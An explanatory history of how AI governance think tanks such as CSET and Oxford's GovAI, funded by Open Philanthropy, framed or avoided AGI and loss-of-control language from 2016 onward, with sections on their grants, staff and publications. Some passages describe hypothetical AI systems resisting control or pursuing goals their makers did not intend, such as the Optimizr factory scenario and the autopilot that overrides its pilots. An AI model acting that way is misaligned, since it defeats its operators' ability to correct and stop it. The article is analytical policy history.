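# How early AI governance think tanks avoided the language of AGI

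## The organisations, their funders and what counts as AGI language

From about 2016, philanthropists who worried about the long-run dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) funded policy programmes at British universities and Washington think tanks. Researchers at some of these programmes wrote openly about machines that might match or outdo people at every kind of thinking. Researchers at others, including the largest, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, hardly mentioned such machines. CSET's staff wrote about talent, chips, data, China and military use. People who share the funders' worry still disagree about whether saying so little about such machines was prudent, and about how far it was deliberate.

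The main funder in this history is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of cognitive work a human can. More exact definitions differ. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* defines it as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) says the term usually means a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the level of human experts. A system that excelled at law, medicine and programming but could not plan a warehouse might meet CNAS's definition but not Open Philanthropy's.

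Open Philanthropy's staff preferred a term of their own. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings on a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation at the time, then listed more specific developments, any one of which would probably qualify:

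- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a change.
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology powerful enough to drive the change directly.

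Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, regardless of how closely the system resembles a human mind. AGI would very likely qualify, but so might a system that only sped up science. Karnofsky was moderately confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and highly confident that it was at least 1%.

This breadth makes it hard to tell which publications discuss the subject. A paper on Chinese surveillance could be about transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense or only about surveillance cameras.

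"AGI language" means any explicit talk of AGI, transformative AI, superintelligence (an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every field), human extinction, or loss of control (an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems). By that definition, Karnofsky's post is full of AGI language, even though he chose a term other than AGI.

Near-term framing means presenting AI policy in terms of current systems and their inputs. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, gave an example in a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris's *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (2019). Toner had just testified to a congressional commission on China, and wanted its members to stop thinking of AI as a widget they could keep inside US borders. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any sentence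 and checking whether it still made sense. This test works well against a proposal to keep machine learning secret, but it would also make any sentence about loss of control sound absurd.

Discretion means holding a concern about AGI but choosing not to voice it to officials or the public. One possible motive is to avoid what the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), called an attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk, even when the idea is already public. In Bostrom's example, a government talks constantly about defending against viral attacks, and an adversary learns that viruses are a promising place to look for weapons. In AI policy, the equivalent fear is that a defence ministry, once told that AGI would be decisive, will hurry to build it. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an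 adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

### The climate around 2016

The heads of large companies now talk about AGI in public, but researchers once found the subject embarrassing. Toner, who began working on AI in San Francisco around 2015 and 2016, described that time in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. She said people underestimate how odd it was for OpenAI's founders to start a company to build AGI. AGI was "not the kind of thing that you talked about in Polite Society", including "Polite Machine Learning Society". By her account, the only other place where serious researchers discussed it was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought.

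Toner was looking back over nine years in which attitudes had changed enormously, which may have sharpened the contrast. But writing from 2016 fits her account. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a body that began at Oxford, gives a similar account in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). He describes GovAI's founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, as "speculative at the time", when the most impressive systems played Go and Atari games.

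AI researchers were somewhat more willing to predict advanced AI on a questionnaire than to discuss it with one another. Karnofsky cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked prominent AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky did not trust these numbers much, since the respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. Still, the survey is some evidence that researchers kept quiet partly out of social convention, and not only out of disbelief. Bostrom used the term "signaling hazard" for this problem, in which serious academics avoid a topic that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves, and the topic goes unstudied.

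Not everyone who took AGI seriously in 2016 expected catastrophe. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she had thought very advanced systems were likely enough within a couple of decades to be worth preparing for. She was drawn in by the prospect of a vast social transformation that could go better or worse, and had never been sure that AI would kill everyone.

### The word, the subject and the belief

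There are several reasons a policy paper might not mention AGI, and critics and defenders of the think tanks sometimes misunderstand each other because they have different ones in mind.

A document may lack the word "AGI" because its writer is avoiding it. Open Philanthropy's description of its first grant to CSET, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is a good example. It doesn't use "AGI", "superintelligence" or "transformative AI", though the grant came out of the budget for risks from advanced AI. Instead, the staff wrote about "advanced AI", accidents and "emergent effects", meaning dangers such as arms races that arise from a whole system and cannot be found in any one part. They also pointed readers to the blog posts where the organisation had set out its case for working on AI, so an official could have found out what the funder thought in an afternoon.

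The writer may instead be avoiding the subject of AGI altogether, under any name. This is discretion if the writer is worried about AGI and deliberately keeps quiet about it. But a writer who expects AGI within their lifetime may also leave it out because they think visa rules are the most useful thing to write about this year.

A writer may also leave out AGI because they don't believe in it. Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is real and probably near. She also called the concept "messy and contested". Colleagues who are unconvinced are not hiding their views when they leave AGI out. Toner was describing the staff in 2025, so her remark is weaker evidence about 2019, though CSET probably didn't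 employ more believers when the idea was less respectable.

A text search can settle whether an author used the word "AGI", and a careful reading will usually show whether they discussed the subject under another name. What the author believed is harder to establish, because outsiders mostly depend on what people later say about themselves. A single think tank can also have a worried funder, a director who chooses words carefully and several dozen analysts who have never given AGI much thought.

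### The bodies

| Body | Founded | Funder | Main audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Private donors, among them Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | Researchers and governments | Threats to human survival, including AI |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | Researchers and the UK government | Near-term and long-run effects of AI |
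| Oxford's AI governance programme, now GovAI | About 2016 | Donors to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, among them Open Philanthropy | Researchers, AI companies and governments | How the world should govern advanced AI |
| Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative, CNAS | 2017 | Open Philanthropy paid for related work at CNAS | US policymakers | AI's effect on conflict and power |
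| CSET, Georgetown | 2019 | Open Philanthropy, with smaller sums from others | US national security officials | AI and national security |

The British centres were open about the subject. One of the two at Cambridge has existential risk in its name. At Oxford, Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*, and Allan Dafoe, who led the governance programme, discussed transformative AI in public. Wiblin and Harris referred listeners who wanted background for the Toner interview to an earlier episode in which Dafoe described how governments might have to adapt to it. Toner described the Oxford group as "a little bit bigger picture" and more global than CSET, which she thought was the obvious academic home for someone interested in US national security policy.

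Open Philanthropy funded both the Oxford researchers, who used AGI language freely, and those in Washington, who mostly did not. Use of the language therefore varied more with the audience than with the funder.

CNAS's language is harder to classify. When it announced its AI initiative in July 2017, Paul Scharre, who led it, spoke of "a new industrial revolution powered by artificial intelligence" (Urwitz 2017, *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*). Taken literally, that is Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But Scharre turned immediately to labour markets and international security, and the announcement does not discuss loss of control. The initiative's later programme did include "the security dimensions of AI safety", alongside crisis stability and the balance of power (CNAS, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

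Open Philanthropy was already funding related work at the Center for a New American Security. In August 2017 it recommended $260,000 for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to finish a manuscript on technological risk, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Toner, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, the grant appealed partly because Danzig had the standing to tell the national security community to think harder about accidents, and it might listen. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records a renewal of $400,352 in September 2018. This looks like a small-scale version of what the funder did next, which was to find an insider whom officials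 trusted and pay for that person to brief them.

### The founding of CSET

The insider was Jason Matheny, who had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) from 2015 to 2018, according to CSET. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Matheny had also been Assistant Director of National Intelligence, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Georgetown University said he had also co-chaired the task force behind the White House's 2016 strategic plan for AI research.

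Matheny's other work also mattered to the funder. He had spent years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy wrote that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and that he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies". It added that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, believes that CSET "only exists because of Jason Matheny". He thinks the funders did not understand China as a security issue, and that only someone they already trusted could have persuaded them.

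In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to set up the centre. Georgetown announced the centre on 28 February, the same day the funder published its own notice, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019). Wiblin and Harris reported that the grant was Open Philanthropy's largest up to then, and disclosed that 80,000 Hours took money from the same donor. The grant was more than 200 times the size of Danzig's first one. The funder hoped that well-advised officials would handle AI's risks better, and worried that the attention might bring premature regulation.

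Most of the founding team came from government or security studies. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Michael Sulmeyer had run cyber policy planning at the Pentagon, James Baker had been chief judge of the military's highest court, and Ben Buchanan had written a book on cybersecurity and statecraft. Tessa Baker, who ran operations, had consulted for government executives. Only Toner came from Open Philanthropy, after nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI. The plan still struck people as extravagant. Toner told ChinaTalk that the response was "A whole organization? Like, four people?" when the founders said they wanted a whole organisation for emerging technology and national security.

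Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* records a further $8 million in January 2021, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. The three grants total $101.92 million. (CSET announced the August increase as $42 million, but the grant page gives the lower figure.) By then Murdick had replaced Matheny as director, so the funder had evidently reconsidered its support and decided to continue. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff. Other donors gave much less. CSET reported that the Hewlett Foundation's support for work on AI and cybersecurity came to $5 million over five years.

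Georgetown University's *The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is established* confirms that the founders planned to spend the first two years on AI and advanced computing. They intended to reconsider after that. They had considered biotechnology but thought a centre at Johns Hopkins was already covering it well. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons were possibilities for later. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that CSET would move on to something else if AI turned out to matter less than expected. The founders chose many of their AI topics based on conversations with officials, who in mid-2019 mostly wanted to know about competition with China.

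## What the think tanks published, and what they left out

CSET's early publications mostly addressed questions that could be answered without a view on AGI. Its founders had heard these questions from officials, who wanted to know which country was ahead in AI, what the lead depended on, and whether the systems that agencies were about to buy would work.

In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) asked who leads in AI, how to measure leadership, and which advantages matter most for strategy. According to CSET's summary of the brief, a country's competitiveness reflects its schools and universities, its access to foreign talent through immigration, and its research collaboration networks. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) covers China's ability to get AI know-how from abroad.

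In their work on talent, the think tanks told officials where skilled people were and how a country might get more of them. They published separate reports on compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, covering chips and who can make them. They also used these inputs to assess whole countries. In a study from around March 2021, CSET researchers judged India's potential by its talent, research, patents, companies and investments, and compute.

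CSET treated data partly as a weak point. In December 2020, CSET researcher Andrew Lohn wrote a primer for policymakers on how attackers can hack machine learning systems, including by corrupting the data the systems learn from. CSET had also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, in 2019 that officials needed clean data for testing.

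Officials wanted to know whether they could trust military AI, and whether they could trust a rival's promises about it. CSET's Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal wrote about gaps in the research on trust between soldiers and machines. According to a more technical CSET brief on arms control, many states had called for limits on military AI, but few people had worked out how to verify that a country was complying.

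Some of this writing made ambitious claims about AI's importance. In a July report on national power, CSET (2021) compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, as Open Philanthropy does in its definition of transformative AI. But CSET's point was that industrialisation had changed what makes a state strong, by making factories matter more. The report's definition of AI, which came from a Pentagon advisory board, covers any information processing that performs "a goal-oriented task", which might include a spreadsheet macro.

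The last theme, accidents, was the closest to the funders' worry. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) explained to officials how AI in power grids, hospitals and weapons might fail, and what the government could do about it. Its 29 pages, including endnotes, never use the terms "AGI", "general intelligence", "superintelligence", "transformative AI", "existential", "extinction" or "loss of control". This was a likely place for such language in CSET's early work, since the subject is AI safety and Toner had come from Open Philanthropy. "Superhuman" occurs twice, once about a ship's vision system and once about speed. The paper comes closest to science fiction in an endnote quoting Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who wondered what to do "if our competitors go to Terminators".

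One brief is not enough to show what several dozen analysts wrote over three years, but this one was more likely to discuss AGI than a paper on visas or chips.

### From loss of control to AI accidents

The AI accidents papers are the best example of how a worry about advanced AI could become something an official would read. Dafoe (2018) stated the original worry plainly in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the Oxford programme. People might build broadly superhuman systems "not fully aligned with human values", which could lead to human extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thought the risk was probably much greater if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety measures take time and resources.

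Technical researchers had turned much of this into engineering problems before CSET existed. In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini launched the DeepMind safety team's blog with a post that sorted technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They expected the three areas to be broad enough to be useful for later research, according to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). Arnold and Toner adopted this framework and thanked Ortega, Maini and the DeepMind team for it.

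A later CSET brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (February 2022), gives the sources of its categories in an endnote, which few officials were likely to read. It traces them to the DeepMind post and to a list of research topics for Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship. So the vocabulary that CSET offered officials came from a laboratory that was trying to build AGI and from CSET's own main funder.

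The funder, Open Philanthropy, also used the word "assurance". Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, lists a few aims that staff had come to think would improve the outcome of transformative AI. These included more work on "high assurance in advanced AI systems" and wider awareness of how hard such assurance is to get. An official who read about assurance in 2021 may not have known that the funder considered it relevant to transformative AI.

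Arnold and Toner defined each category by the way a system fails:

- In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause the system to malfunction.
- In a failure of specification, the system is trying to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended.
- In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

They illustrated these with twelve invented accidents, most of them based on real incidents. Six are failures of robustness. In one, a missile defence system called Global Eye mistakes an odd glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks up the interceptors, and commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

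The specification failures are closer to the classic fears about AGI. In one example, a chip manufacturer installs software called Optimizr, which accepts broad goals instead of exact commands and runs thousands of simulations a minute to find ways of meeting them. Managers tell it to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. It overheats the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, because if the factory makes no chips, the packaging line has nothing to package and can't stop unexpectedly. The company goes bankrupt. People who worry about AGI tell nearly the same story about a superintelligent system with the whole world at its disposal, but here the damage is limited to one company.

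Arnold and Toner did not draw these parallels themselves, but most parts of the long-run worry have a counterpart in their brief.

| The long-run worry | Its counterpart in the 2021 brief | The illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend | Specification | Optimizr destroys a chip factory's machines to meet a target |
| People cannot understand, correct or stop a system | Assurance | An autopilot counteracts the pilots and the plane crashes |
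| A system works in familiar conditions and fails badly in new ones | Robustness | Global Eye mistakes glare for missiles |
| Rivals hurry and skip precautions | Competitive pressure, one of five risk factors | Boeing rushed the 737 MAX, a real case without machine learning |

Arnold and Toner mentioned loss of control itself in only one sentence of the brief. They wrote that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", either by design or because it had learned to do so in training. People who worry about AGI fear the second possibility, but the accident scenario that follows illustrates only the first. On descent into Dallas, a wiring fault causes an autopilot to bank hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a feature called "smart stabilization" dampens their sudden inputs, as its engineers designed it to, and the plane hits a hotel. None of the brief's scenarios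 involves a system that has learned to resist.

The more important omission is the reason to expect the danger to grow. In Dafoe's agenda, AI systems are dangerous because they may become more capable than people in ways that matter. Arnold and Toner described AI as powerful but "profoundly fragile", without common sense and easy to fool. They listed five risk factors: competitive pressure, complex surroundings, operation too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one model. The system's capability is not on the list. They thought future versions might be less prone to accidents, though they saw no guarantee of it and expected flawed older versions to stay in use for decades. Their account implies that better AI would probably reduce the danger, whereas Dafoe's implies that it may kill people.

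The remedies differ for the same reason. Arnold and Toner wanted companies and agencies to share information about accidents and near misses, on the model of the federal database of aviation incidents. This works well when there are survivors and investigators after each accident, but it would help less against a system that people got only one chance to control. They also asked for a national testbed where developers could stress-test their systems, and for federal money for AI safety research, which they said got almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI each year. Both would be useful under either account. Finally, they asked for international cooperation, possibly including China, since every country with advanced AI faces accidents.

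The companion series, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, was drier. In the introduction to its overview, CSET contrasted machine learning with aircraft engineering, where designers can guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. No one can yet give such guarantees for machine learning. CSET described AI safety as the search for technical ways to make systems work safely and reliably. It stated that the overview left out other issues, such as how to fit AI into existing networks and how to train the people who operate it.

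A later brief in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, Tim Rudner and Toner's December 2021 instalment on specification, came closer to the original subject. It includes the stories of King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the genie in the lamp, in which people get what they wished for, though it may not be what they wanted. Rudner and Toner took the comparison from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist well known for warning about machines that escape human control. They added an example from economics, in which an agent's incentives diverge from their employer's. That is a fair summary of the alignment problem. But they wrote that the problem was becoming more important because machine learning was being used in higher-stakes and more complex settings, so here too the danger grows with deployment.

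An official who acted on these papers would have funded research that people worried about AGI also wanted, but would have had little reason to ask what the largest laboratories were trying to build.

### The Malicious Use report and the Oxford agenda

Narrowing the subject was common before CSET opened. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) had 26 authors, many of whom worried about advanced AI. They included Toner, then at Open Philanthropy, Dafoe and Garfinkel of the Oxford programme, Paul Scharre of CNAS, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. The University of Cambridge presented it as a warning about what "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists" could do with AI.

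*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. It was also limited to deliberate harm, in which someone uses AI or compromises an AI system to undermine somebody else's security. Its examples from digital, physical and political security included automated phishing, swarms of small drones and faked videos. The second limit excluded most of what Open Philanthropy worried about, including a "race to the bottom" on AI safety between competing groups. Brundage and colleagues called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the scope of the document.

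*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also mentioned human-level AI but set it aside. It cited a survey in which nearly all the AI researchers expected AI to match and then exceed people at every task on the list, and most thought this more likely than not within fifty years. It called the consequences "difficult to conceptualize" and outside its primary scope, though it promised to return to them briefly in the conclusion. Readers therefore learned that there was a larger subject and why the report didn't cover it. *AI Accidents*, published three years later, included no such notice.

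The Oxford researchers wrote for different readers and discussed AI beyond human ability much more openly. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked what policy would have to achieve in a world with superintelligent machines, a prospect they called speculative. GovAI (2018) listed a later version of that paper in its annual report, next to a survey of experts on when AI would exceed human performance.

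Dafoe's agenda is the fullest statement of how the Oxford programme understood its subject. Dafoe expected AI to become superhuman at most important tasks within the century. To show what preparing for this would involve, he described a leading laboratory that realises, a year after he was writing, that a big push would give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These might include persuasion, cyber operations, engineering and AI research itself. Governments and the laboratory would need to know how to build such systems safely, how to deploy them, and how to stop firms and countries from racing.

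Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- Shifts in power, or crises too fast for people to manage, could lead to war between great powers, possibly nuclear war.
- Superhuman systems with the wrong values could cause human extinction.
- Competition could force everyone to give up what they value, bit by bit, to keep pace with rivals.

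The first two would have suited a Washington think tank. The third is the one missing from *AI Accidents*, and the fourth would be hard to explain to anyone in a short briefing.

Even in this document, Dafoe wrote "advanced AI" rather than "AGI", and explained in a footnote that the phrase means systems much more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, without implying that they must be general. Dafoe also used "transformative AI" more loosely than Karnofsky had, to cover radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, including some smaller than the Industrial Revolution. This was partly tactical, because a broader concept would let the field "contribute to and benefit from the broader conversation" about AI, most of which was about smaller effects. Dafoe recognised that it might also lead researchers to neglect the largest effects. CSET's staff faced the same trade-off, in a setting where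 nearly all discussion of AI was part of that broader conversation.

Dafoe also said openly that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks because it was written for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritize them. Many of these readers were in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The people Dafoe thanked included Toner, Carrick Flynn, Michael Page and Remco Zwetsloot, who all later worked at CSET, so at least some of CSET's researchers knew the Oxford version of the subject well.

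Dafoe wanted researchers to model AI progress as a function of compute, talent, data and time, to forecast when dangerous capabilities would arrive. CSET's analysts also studied compute, talent and data, but mostly to find out which country had more of them. The same measurements, such as a count of a country's AI researchers, might be useful for both purposes, which is one reason it is hard to infer a think tank's motives from its list of publications.

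Dafoe did raise the subject with an American security audience, in a talk on 25 January 2018 at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), whose members study nuclear weapons and war. The abstract, in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), moves from inequality and the balance of power to the lack of any apparent ceiling on AI's capabilities and the prospect of superhuman ones. But a speaker risked less at an academic seminar than in a bad meeting at the Pentagon, and Dafoe was not asking the audience to do anything immediately.

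### General AI in China

The main exceptions at CSET were two of its China specialists, Huey-meei Chang and William Hannas, who was formerly of the CIA. Their 2021 article *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, in a journal from the National Defense University's press, described a state-backed Chinese plan to get ahead in AI by modelling human cognition.

In July 2022, Hannas, Chang and colleagues published a longer study, *China's Advanced AI Research*, which set out to establish who in China was taking what steps towards general AI. By this they meant broadly capable AI that works autonomously in new circumstances. They disliked the term "AGI" because they thought it tied the idea too closely to human minds, and so encouraged people to overlook Chinese research that didn't try to imitate the human mind. They took their solution from the usual Chinese phrase, which puts "general" before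 "artificial intelligence", so that it describes the AI and makes no claim about a human-like general intelligence. They hoped that the rarer Chinese phrase modelled on the Western "AGI" would not become common.

This was an argument about definitions, and they still discussed the subject. They described around 30 organisations working on conventional machine learning, on AI modelled on the brain, or on connections between brains and computers. They also discussed an idea that most of CSET's early readers would not have seen in its publications: if AI can generate better versions of itself, the leading country will pull further and further ahead. They did not rule out human-level AI, but they did not think it especially likely.

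Hannas and colleagues wanted the United States to have a "watchboard", a system that would collect signs of Chinese progress towards general AI and alert analysts to them. They had built a prototype, and reported one success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, which an outside researcher had dropped from a 2017 survey of AGI programmes. In 2021 their searches found a revived AI institute there, with ties to companies that had their own AGI programmes, and a professor who described one technical problem as the key to AGI.

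They did not recognise Wuhan as a centre for this work until the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a general AI platform there. They had noticed two unusual state grants to brain researchers in the city, of about $10.2 million and $2.8 million, but treated them as outliers. The average grant for such projects was under $120,000. They also missed the opening of an AI computing centre in Wuhan in May 2021. They candidly presented this failure as a reason to build a better system.

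The 2022 study is evidence that CSET's managers did not simply forbid work on AGI. Dewey Murdick, by then the director, helped frame the study, and Toner was its "red teamer", the colleague whose job is to attack an argument before outsiders do. The study also complicates the idea that people from the AI safety community would be the ones to bring up AGI. Its lead author was a retired intelligence analyst, and Toner's own brief from the year before had left AGI out.

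But the danger in the 2022 study is mainly that China might get there first. The study expresses concern about whether the United States and other democracies could compete. It describes the literature on AI safety as full of hypothetical risks and disaster scenarios, and proposes using that literature to identify warning signs to look for in China. Officials could read the study closely and worry about China without worrying that people might lose control of AI.

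In CSET's blunter follow-up from July 2023, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, Hannas and three colleagues openly used "artificial general intelligence" as another name for broadly capable AI. They examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. They concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. By then ChatGPT had been out for eight months, and CSET could present the finding as a challenge to emerging international norms on AI safeguards.

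### The omissions

Four subjects are hard to find in CSET's work from 2019 to 2021, and *AI Accidents* is the fairest place to check for each.

Timelines are one thing the think tanks left out. Arnold and Toner drew their scenarios from AI that "already exists or likely soon will". They opened by claiming that the world was on the threshold of a new industrial revolution, but the dates they gave were for electricity, which reached half of American homes only in 1925, 45 years after Edison's patent on the light bulb. That comparison suggests AI would be adopted slowly. Three years earlier, Dafoe had given officials and scholars odds for the technology itself, with roughly a 10% chance within a decade, and 25% within two, of AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. The figures came from a survey that asked AI experts when AI would be better than all humans at all tasks. Dafoe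 warned that they weren't especially reliable, but they showed readers that the experts took the possibility seriously.

When CSET's writers discussed timelines, they did so in work on China. Hannas and colleagues cited a survey in which the median Chinese researcher expected human-level AI in 28 years and the median American in 76. They called the forecasts guesswork and were more interested in the gap, which they took as a sign that Chinese scientists were more comfortable with the idea of human-level AI.

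*AI Accidents* describes loss of control only on a small scale, in the sentence about resisting control and in the autopilot that counteracts its pilots. All but one of the accidents in the brief are limited in reach. The grid fails across a region, the chlorine drifts towards one city, and the shipping line spills one tanker's cargo. The exception is the missile exchange, and even there the machine only starts a war that people then fight. Arnold and Toner were willing to imagine mass death, so squeamishness doesn't explain why they didn't describe a system that nobody could ever switch off.

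The brief does not mention any company's aim to build AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI both had that aim, but they appear only in the acknowledgements and endnotes respectively, as sources of technical work. The brief focuses on companies that use AI, such as utilities, chemical plants and carmakers. By contrast, Hannas and colleagues reported in their study of China that Alibaba's research academy wanted to develop the world's leading AGI model, and that a national laboratory led by Baidu intended to build a platform for general AI. When they cited OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example of AI's growing range, they mentioned its use in customer service, therapy, disinformation and literature. American officials learned more from this study about the ambitions of companies in Hangzhou and Beijing than about those of OpenAI, even though OpenAI's founders had said publicly that it was founded to build AGI.

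The last omission is rules for the developers of the strongest models. The earlier documents went further, despite their limits. Brundage and colleagues, who looked only five years ahead, suggested studying pre-publication risk assessments, licences for access to dangerous systems, and the monitoring of AI-relevant resources. Part of Dafoe's agenda covered standards, verification and enforcement as ways to avoid or end a race. Arnold and Toner wanted NIST to build testing capacity, but did not propose requiring developers to pass any test before releasing a model. Their most demanding suggestion was that the government might require companies to disclose certain kinds of accidents.

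## The case for discretion

When Open Philanthropy explained its January 2019 grant to CSET, it listed regulation as one of the risks. Its staff thought that heavy government involvement in AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might prompt it by drawing attention to AI and security. They made the grant anyway, partly because they believed CSET's founders shared their caution and were "well-positioned to communicate carefully". CSET's staff reviewed this explanation before publication, so they knew their funder hoped they would communicate carefully.

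Open Philanthropy worried about any attention to AI as a security matter, not just attention to AGI, so a report on Chinese drones might have done the damage as easily as one on superintelligence. The staff also worried that CSET's advice might come too early to be useful, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still "speculative and poorly understood."

No single document seems to contain the funders' or founders' full case for saying little about AGI. Parts of it appear in grant pages, blog posts and careers advice from 2016 to 2020.

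### Superiority and security

Open Philanthropy took part of its argument for the grant from Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary whose work it had already funded. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig argued that a technological lead doesn't guarantee a country's safety. Superior weapons may deter attacks but not accidents. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money for safety. As more countries use complex systems that nobody fully understands, those systems interact in unplanned ways. So the United States should expect a greater risk of losing control of what it builds as its lead grows.

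Danzig saw no way to eliminate these risks or even estimate them reliably, and thought that keeping a human "in the loop" helped little and would help less over time. He wanted the armed forces to shift some of their effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents, and to design systems that can recover from failure. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, contingency plans and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that another country releases by accident could harm the United States too.

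Open Philanthropy's staff counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks from advanced AI. One emergent effect would be a first strike by a country that fears it must use its weapons or lose them. The staff thought the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse.

This suggests a good reason to talk to officials about accidents before AGI, although Open Philanthropy did not spell it out. Officials who equate superiority with security will probably want to get AGI first if they hear that it would be the most powerful technology in history. Those who have already absorbed Danzig's argument are more likely to ask how anyone would control it.

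### Not knowing what to ask for

In a 2020 Open Philanthropy post, Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant and led the organization's work on AI governance, gave another reason for restraint. He wrote that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals" would help. These are goals people can work towards now, such as passing a law, in the hope of a better outcome from transformative AI later. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might put countries with lower safety standards ahead. Faster AI progress might make everyone richer and so make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe.

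Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" because he could not tell whether reaching a goal would have a positive or negative effect. He showed in a footnote why this matters so much to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and each one costs $50,000. Open Philanthropy was happy to fund long shots that mostly fail, but a risk of harm makes them much less cost-effective. Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in grants for technical research.

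Open Philanthropy mostly funded research, training and advice, along with advocacy for the few goals its staff had come to trust, such as better assurance. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 and estimated that 22 went almost entirely to AI governance. Much of the work dealt with "more immediate, tractable issues", and the people doing it didn't need to be interested in transformative AI.

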